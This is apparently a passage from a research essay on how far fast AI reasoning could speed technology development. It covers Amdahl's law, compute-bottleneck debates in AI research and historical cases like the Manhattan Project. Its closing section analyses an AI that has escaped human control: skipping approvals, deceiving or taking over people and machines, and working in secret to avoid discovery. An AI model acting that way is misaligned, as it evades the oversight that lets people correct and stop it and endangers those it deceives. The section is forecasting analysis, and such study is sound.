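With ten times as much reasoning, research goes between 1.8 and 3.2 times as fast for every value of ρ in the table, so ρ makes little difference. But ρ matters a great deal at the much larger amounts of reasoning that people expect from advanced AI.

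The formula is easier to judge when ρ is translated into a number of experiments. In the project with 20 cycles, each cycle takes two weeks of thinking and four of testing, so the weight of reasoning is one third. With unlimited reasoning, thinking takes no time, and whatever time remains goes to tests of four weeks each:

| ρ | Highest speedup | Weeks left of 120 | Experiments left of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
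| −1 | 1.5 | 80 | 20 |
| −0.4 | 2.8 | 44 | 11 |
| −0.2 | 7.6 | 16 | 4 |
| −0.1 | 58 | 2 | 0.5 |

So if ρ is −0.2 for this project, perfect reasoners could finish it with about four experiments. A value of −0.1 would leave time for only half an experiment, so ρ can't be −0.1 if the project needs even one full test.

### The dispute over AI research

Most of the argument about ρ concerns AI research, where an experiment usually means training a model and computing power is scarce. Tom Davidson applies the formula in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on whether AI could rapidly improve its own software without more computers.

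Davidson was responding to Epoch AI, which had noted that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, ρ would be about −0.4, and unlimited reasoning could make progress at most about six times as fast. Davidson says economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, but he thinks the value for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

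Some of his reasons are general. Economists usually estimate the elasticity from changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, so applying it to a millionfold increase in thought is a huge extrapolation. Their data cover increases in the number of workers, but not in how smart or fast workers are. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise, and fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise in days.

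Other reasons are specific to AI. More efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same computers, so the number of experiments isn't fixed. Researchers can also test ideas on small models or stop unpromising runs early. Davidson therefore finds it implausible that the maximum speedup is below ten. But his argument is partly circular, because a belief about the maximum speedup is itself a belief about ρ.

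A commenter on a forum copy of the essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* objected to the formula. The commenter imagined a company with today's computers and only one researcher, a slow thinker called Bob. With ρ = −0.4, the formula could suggest that billions of superintelligences would make progress only a few times as fast as Bob, although today's companies obviously progress much faster than he would. Davidson found a related point compelling, that computing power has grown far more than the research workforce since 2012 without either becoming a hard bottleneck.

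Davidson replied that the objection is weaker if what matters is the number of experiments close in size to the largest models. That number has probably not grown much, because the largest models have grown too. He also conceded that experiments that must be run one after another would slow progress somewhat.

The AI researchers Forethought interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected computing power for experiments to be a bottleneck. They still thought abundant AI labour might make progress between 2 and 20 times as fast.

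In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity directly. They collected 27 observations of wages, staff numbers and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies buy a lot more computing power per employee when it gets cheaper relative to wages, computing power and staff are good substitutes.

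Their first estimate of the elasticity was 2.58, high enough that there would be no ceiling on what extra thinkers could achieve without more experiments. Their second estimate, which counted only experiments near the size of the largest models, was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra thinkers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

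The second result is particularly weak. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of what each company used for training. The size of the training runs then appears on both sides of their equation, which by itself pulls the estimate towards zero.

The assumption may also be far off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs. The error would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

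Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also find the evidence mixed, because nobody knows how well small experiments will predict what works in ever larger models.

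Even a good estimate would describe only one moment. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* points out that the formula leaves out how accumulated ideas make later experiments more productive. Better algorithms, for example, reduce the compute needed for every later training run.

### Evidence for other technologies

Davidson's strongest arguments apply mainly to software, where a better algorithm can make the next training run cheaper. Developing a better drug doesn't shorten the next clinical trial. Drug developers can run small-scale tests, such as experiments on mice, but the results often don't carry over to people. Chan and colleagues expect that biology might have to rely more on slow, noisy or costly feedback from the real world.

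The closest estimates for technology in general cover the whole American economy. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) measures new ideas by patent applications from 1968 to 2019. It estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8 between research workers and research capital, such as laboratories and computers. With equal weights, the ceiling is between 5 and 16.

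*The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth* (Ekerdt, 2024) also finds that labour and capital are complements in research, meaning that neither easily replaces the other. It attributes at least 77 percent of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s to inputs other than labour.

These results suggest that thought alone has limits, but they don't measure how well thought can replace experiments. Growiec and colleagues build their capital series from past spending on research and development, which is a crude substitute for a count of experiments. We also can't learn anything from their workforce figures about researchers who think a thousand times as fast.

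No direct estimate seems to exist for any particular physical technology, such as aircraft engines or vaccines. Making one would require comparing similar projects that used different mixtures of calculation and testing, and the wings of the 767 and 787 are only two cases. If the economy-wide range applied to the project with 20 cycles, that project would still need between 6 and 12 experiments, even with unlimited reasoning.

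## Do divisions measured in human projects carry over to development led by AI?

Suppose an AI that needed no time to think had taken charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. If every factory and test had still taken as long as it did, the project would have produced the uranium bomb at most 1.3 times as fast. But an AI would probably have run the project differently from Groves, and other people might have treated its plans differently from his. Some of these differences would raise the limit of 1.3 and others would lower it.

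### When cheap thought changes the work

Managers plan projects around whatever is scarce. In 1942 nobody could predict which method of making bomb material would work best, so the American government paid for several at once. Utilities in the 1970s started building reactors with about a third of the design finished, because waiting for the rest would have delayed construction. In both cases, people did extra building to make up for thinking that hadn't been done. If AI made thinking abundant, a manager might rule out the weaker methods on paper or finish the design before building. Some of the months historically counted as production would then disappear, though nobody can tell from the record how many.

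John Gustafson's 1988 reply to Amdahl includes a formula for work that changes with the resources. His group at Sandia National Laboratories had used 1,024 processors to solve enlarged versions of three scientific problems, more than 1,000 times as fast as one processor would have. Amdahl's formula seemed to make such results very unlikely. Gustafson explained that the sequential part of a job hardly grows when people enlarge the rest. If a is the share of the new machine's running time that goes to the sequential part, and N is the number of processors working on the rest, then:

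scaled speedup = a + (1 − a) × N

Suppose a team spends five weeks thinking and five weeks on an experiment, and AI makes its thinking 100 times as fast. By Amdahl's formula, the team finishes the same work in 5.05 weeks, a speedup of 1.98. If the team still takes ten weeks and thinks throughout the first five, it gets through 50.5 times as much work by Gustafson's formula.

A lead time ends when a particular technology works, so the target is fixed and Amdahl's formula usually applies. The team's extra 495 weeks' worth of thought shortens the lead time only if it replaces an experiment, improves a factory or prevents a mistake.

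Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, estimate how much such changes could add in AI research. They imagine a "superhuman coder" that makes programming about 100 times as fast but leaves people to choose the experiments. If programming had taken up half of the research time, Amdahl's formula would again give a speedup of 1.98. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast about 5, because they expect the company to change how it works:

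| Change | Effect on the speed of research |
|---|---|
| Giving the most valuable project all the computing power for a while | 1.5–3 |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2–2 |
| Losing less computing power to bugs and idle machines | 1.2–2 |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1–1.5 |
| Copies of one AI sharing the same blind spots | 0.8–1 |

The first change works because extra computers help a team more when programming takes less time. A team that now gets a fifth of a company's computers would work only about 1.5 times as fast with all of them, because the machines would sit idle while the team wrote code. If writing the code took no time, the team could work about five times as fast.

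Multiplying the five effects gives a speedup of about 5.8, but the effects are guesses, and multiplying them probably exaggerates the total. When Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same method for a more capable AI, they got a speedup of 417, which they considered too high. Two other methods, based on small surveys of AI researchers, gave about 25. Still, a company would probably gain something by reorganising, and Amdahl's formula leaves out that gain.

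AI could also shorten the other kinds of delay directly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI systems will design robots and manage the people who build the first ones, until robots can build factories and more robots.

Using AI to speed up paperwork is less promising. An AI could draft a grant application in minutes, but biomedical researchers wait 12 to 18 months between submitting a proposal and receiving the money, according to Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. Most proposals also need years of revision and resubmission. An AI would save a few weeks by drafting faster, and might save a whole round of resubmission if it wrote a better proposal.

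An AI's ability to persuade could matter more than its ability to draft documents. A more convincing adviser might have saved several of the six months between Bush first seeing the MAUD report and Roosevelt giving his "OK".

### Is *AI 2027* a bet against Amdahl's law?

Kokotajlo and Lifland go on to forecast much larger speedups. For each level of AI, they estimate how long people alone would need to reach the next level without more computing power. Then they estimate how much faster the AI would make the work:

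| AI system | Speed of research, compared with people alone | Years people alone would need to reach the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 (or none, with 15% probability) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – |

In the forecast, steps that would take people more than a century in total take about one year. The estimates are very uncertain. For the last step, the 80 percent range for people working without AI runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

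In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), the software engineer Steve Newman objects that speedups this large require almost every part of research to get faster. By Amdahl's formula, research can go 250 times as fast only if the steps that don't speed up originally took at most 0.4 percent of the time. For a speedup of 2,000, the limit is 0.05 percent, or 17 days in 95 years.

Newman considers research made up of 200 activities, each at least 0.1 percent of the work. If AI is no better than people at ten of them, those ten make up at least 1 percent of the work, and research can go at most 100 times as fast.

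Ryan Greenblatt replied that the forecast's definitions rule this case out, because they require a superhuman AI researcher to do the whole job at least as well as the best people and 30 times as fast. That includes the ten activities that are hard to speed up, so Newman's limit rises from 100 to 3,000. In Greenblatt's view, only a shortage of something other than labour, mainly computing power, could then slow research.

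Newman accepted this in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* and withdrew the objection, but added that such broad definitions might make the milestones take longer to reach. He still found the largest speedups hard to believe while supplies of computing power, real-world data and human experts stayed roughly the same.

Greenblatt's reply works for AI research but not for most other technologies. Forecasters can define an AI as better than people at everything a researcher does, but that AI would still have to wait for concrete to set and for a patient's immune system to respond. The forecast itself leaves out better computer chips, because new designs take a long time to produce at scale. Laboratories and factories are the scarce resource in developing a bomb or a medicine, as computing power is in AI research, and they accounted for much of the critical path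 in the historical cases.

Another commenter compared Newman's argument to saying that people couldn't build an aircraft far heavier than any bird within a thousand years because evolution needs millions. People used methods that gave results within years instead of speeding up evolution, and an AI might similarly avoid any method that needs months of experiments. Newman answered that current AI systems were nowhere near able to plan around their own weaknesses.

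A finished project shows only one route to a technology. Tracing the critical path of the uranium bomb shows how long enrichment took at Oak Ridge, but not whether a quicker method was available. However, an AI can find a quicker route only if one exists. If a drug's side effects take a year to appear, for example, there may be no way to learn about them in a month.

### What slow companies can and can't show

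Greenblatt and Lifland try to make up for the lack of evidence about very fast researchers by comparing imaginary AI companies. They infer the benefit of faster researchers from the progress a company would lose with slower ones.

One reader objected that AI companies have adapted to their present mix of people and machines. A company that had always had slow researchers would have automated more of its routine testing and arranged for its big training runs to finish sooner, so it would suffer less than a normal company whose staff suddenly slowed down. By the same reasoning, the fast company would presumably need time to reorganise before it got the full benefit of its new researchers.

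The comparison doesn't work for a project with fixed physical steps, because slower thinking can delay such a project far more than faster thinking would speed it up. By the estimates above, thinking held up the uranium bomb for between 2 and 8 of the 35 months after September 1942. If everyone had thought 50 times as slowly, those months would have become 100 to 400, and the project would have taken about 4 to 12 times as long. Thinking 50 times as fast would have sped the project up by a factor of at most 1.3.

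### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that technology in general could progress rapidly. It estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the research effort that AI could supply grows at least 25-fold. The 25 comes from multiplying two yearly gains: computing power for running AI systems grows about 2.5-fold, and efficiency improves about tenfold. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would start to grow extremely fast.

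The paper then estimates that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of progress in that time. This estimate allows for ideas getting harder to find and for researchers duplicating each other's work. In the paper's conservative scenario, research effort grows ten million-fold.

The calculation so far covers only thinking. To allow for experiments and equipment, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* rounds the required growth up to 1,000-fold and multiplies it by ten. The resulting 10,000-fold growth is still far below the growth in the conservative scenario.

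The extra factor of ten is an assumption, and the conclusion depends on it. If thought can replace experiments fairly easily, ten may be generous. If it can't, no amount of thought is enough, because the speed of progress has a ceiling. With equal weights, the economy-wide estimates of the elasticity of substitution by Growiec and colleagues imply a ceiling of between 5 and 16 times the current speed. A century of progress in a decade requires 10 times the current speed, so those estimates don't settle whether it is possible.

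The paper also argues that the slowest fields don't limit average progress. Mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could advance so far that the decade would bring a century of progress overall, even if medicine stood still. Mathematics advanced rapidly in 2026 without needing factories or laboratories, which makes this more believable. But an average is little help in forecasting a single technology. A vaccine can't arrive before its trials end, even if other fields advance quickly.

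### Why AI might save less than the record suggests

The historical share of thinking could also be too high a limit on the time AI can save. AI tends to take over the easiest reasoning first. If a project includes 30 months of thinking and AI can do 20 months' worth of it, the other 10 months still delay the project.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the AI agents' papers. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve, so the limit may be temporary.

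People may also have to check an AI's conclusions before they spend money on them. Suppose a round of thinking used to take two weeks, and an AI now finishes it in minutes, but a reviewer needs three days to approve the result. The whole round is then less than five times as fast, and a faster AI could save only minutes more.

More designs can also mean a longer wait for tests. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, divide discovery into four stages: finding a question, having an idea, designing candidates and testing them. They calculate research productivity by multiplying the productivity of the stages:

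ω = α × β × γ × δ

Here α is the chance that a team comes up with a question in a given period, β measures how readily it finds a useful idea by combining existing ones, γ is the chance that a design passes its test, and δ is the number of tests each scientist can do in a given period.

Agrawal and colleagues emphasise that a bottleneck in any stage can hold back the whole process, but their formula has no Amdahl ceiling. If AI makes γ ten times as high, productivity rises tenfold even if testing is no faster, because a team that needed 20 tests on average now needs two. The gain is still limited, because γ can't be higher than 1 and the team always needs at least one test. The formula measures output per scientist, not calendar time. In the model, better designs reduce the number of scientists a team needs, but they would shorten the project only if the tests had to run one after another.

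An AI that proposes more designs does not change γ if each design is no more likely to work. Agrawal and colleagues describe GNoME, an AI system that examined more than two million possible crystals and predicted that 380,000 would be stable. A laboratory that made and tested ten of these a day would need 104 years to finish. Agrawal and colleagues also cite evidence that after AlphaFold began predicting the shapes of proteins, specialist laboratories hired more biologists to check and interpret its predictions.

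A long list of candidates delays a technology only if the good ones are far down the list. A reader of Blekhman's essay suggested checking this by testing two or three low-ranked candidates alongside the top ones and seeing whether the top ones succeed more often. If they do, researchers can leave the rest of the list for later without delaying the technology.

Agrawal and colleagues also assume that human judgement will stay indispensable in parts of science for about ten years. This may underestimate AI. One of their examples of tasks that are hard for AI is ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles on which the best systems had scored 54 percent by January 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent.

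### Biology and the people who run it

Blekhman is sceptical mainly because biomedical researchers have to wait for grants, patients, mice of the right genotype, ethics approvals, contracts between universities and peer reviewers, rather than because of limits to AI's intelligence. He argues that AI currently improves almost none of these. In his example, reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5 percent of a project's time, so making them 100 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5 percent.

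The 5 percent is only an illustration, and it leaves out designing experiments and interpreting results.

Blekhman cites Capable, a San Francisco company that says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. AI drug design is only one of the six parts of its system. To save time, the company built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and kept vets on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speedup came from reorganising the laboratory, not from the AI.

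That is fair, but the example also shows that money can shorten some of the waits on his list. Keeping vets on standby makes much more sense for a laboratory that has a new design every day than for one that needs months to think of its next drug. Faster thinking may therefore have shortened the other delays indirectly, by making it worthwhile to spend money on them.

Kapoor and colleagues take a similar position on society as a whole. They expect AI to be transformative, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. Their example is the argument that AI won't cure most diseases quickly because clinical trials take years. They agree that trials are the bottleneck, but they think the analysis should go on to ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, or whether regulators could work differently. On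 this view, historical trial times reflect the institutions of their period, which people can change.

Governments can also lengthen institutional delays. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* describes how the American government in 2026 ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, the company had disabled both models for every customer. A research project that relied on either one would have stopped that day.

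Faster work can make officials more careful. The FDA supervisor in Miller's story worried that a four-month insulin review would look rushed, and an AI that finished the review in an afternoon would probably not have eased that worry. Regulators might also want more evidence for an AI's unfamiliar designs than they would for designs from a company they had dealt with for decades.

### How each share could change

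The invented 120-month project from the discussion of Amdahl's law shows how widely the results could differ:

| Months | Thinking | Experiment | Production | Institutional | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human project | 30 | 48 | 24 | 18 | 120 | 1 |
| Instant thinking, nothing else changes | 0 | 48 | 24 | 18 | 90 | 1.33 |
| Instant thinking also halves experiments and production | 0 | 24 | 12 | 18 | 54 | 2.2 |
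| People check the AI's work, and approvals take twice as long | 10 | 48 | 24 | 36 | 118 | 1.02 |

The share of *thinking* will almost certainly fall in a project led by a capable AI. Most of the remaining thinking time will be spent by people checking the AI's conclusions and deciding what to do about them. The historical share still limits how much time faster thinking can save directly, but not how much time better thinking can save in the laboratory or the factory.

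*Experiments* will probably take fewer months when AI leads development but make up a larger share of the total. If they took 40 of the 68 months between Boyer's plan and the approval of insulin, and thinking took 10, removing the thinking time would raise their share from 59 to 69 percent. Better reasoning would have to eliminate more than a third of the experiment time to return the share to 59 percent. That may be feasible for work like designing genes, but it would be hard for trials that had to follow patients for months.

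The share of *production* should rise at first for the same reason. The first robots have to be built in factories that already exist, so historical production times are a reasonable guide to the first technologies that AI develops. They would become a poor guide if robots could later build factories quickly, without the worker turnover that DuPont had at Hanford.

*Institutional delay* is the hardest to carry over because it varied so much between human projects. The US Army accepted the SCR-584 prototype within months, for example, while the Navy never answered Taylor's letter. How long the delay lasted depended on who wanted the technology and who feared it. A forecaster would learn more by asking how today's officials, funders and courts are likely to treat a particular AI project than by averaging the historical shares.

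### An AI that acts without permission

All this assumes the AI works for people who follow the rules. An AI that had escaped human control, or whose owner ignored the law, would not need to wait for a grant, an ethics committee or a construction permit. No committee chairman could delay it by filing its report away, and it would not have to stop for a moratorium like the one on recombinant DNA.

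AI-led development might save a lot of time. Thinking and institutional delay together account for at most 50 of the 80 months between Hahn and Strassmann's discovery of fission and the bombing of Hiroshima. An AI that started work on the uranium bomb at that discovery, thought instantly and needed nobody's approval would still have needed at least 30 months, assuming it could use everything the Manhattan Project later built and each plant and test took as long as it really did. It would have been at most 2.7 times as fast as the actual project, compared with 1.45 times for instant thinking alone.

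Ignoring regulators can also change the point at which the lead time ends. Lilly had insulin crystals from its first sizeable batch in December 1979, 34 months before the FDA approved the product. An AI that wanted only the substance could have stopped there. Many of the later tests were meant to protect patients and satisfy officials, but Lilly also needed them to learn whether people could take the product safely.

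For the bomb, though, the conclusion depends mostly on the generous assumption about factories. Official approval gave the Manhattan Project its land, workers, graphite and silver. The years spent persuading the government were a delay, but nobody could have built Oak Ridge without its help. An AI that skipped the persuasion would have to obtain the same resources in secret, or find a way to build a bomb without them.

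Secrecy also causes delays. An AI without a body would depend on people or machines it could hire, deceive or take over, and would have to wait for them. It could not openly ask other researchers for unpublished results. It would probably have few laboratories, so it would have to try rival approaches one after another instead of all at once. Large plants and noisy tests would be especially risky, because discovery could end the project. Anthropic's customers lost their models within hours, and an AI that depended on somebody else's computers could lose those computers as quickly.

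How much delay an AI acting alone would avoid or add depends on the technology. A computer program needs no factory and few physical tests, so the AI would avoid most institutional delay and add little new delay. For a technology that needs plants like those at Oak Ridge, production could take longer than it did in the human project if the AI first had to build its own robots and factories without anyone noticing.
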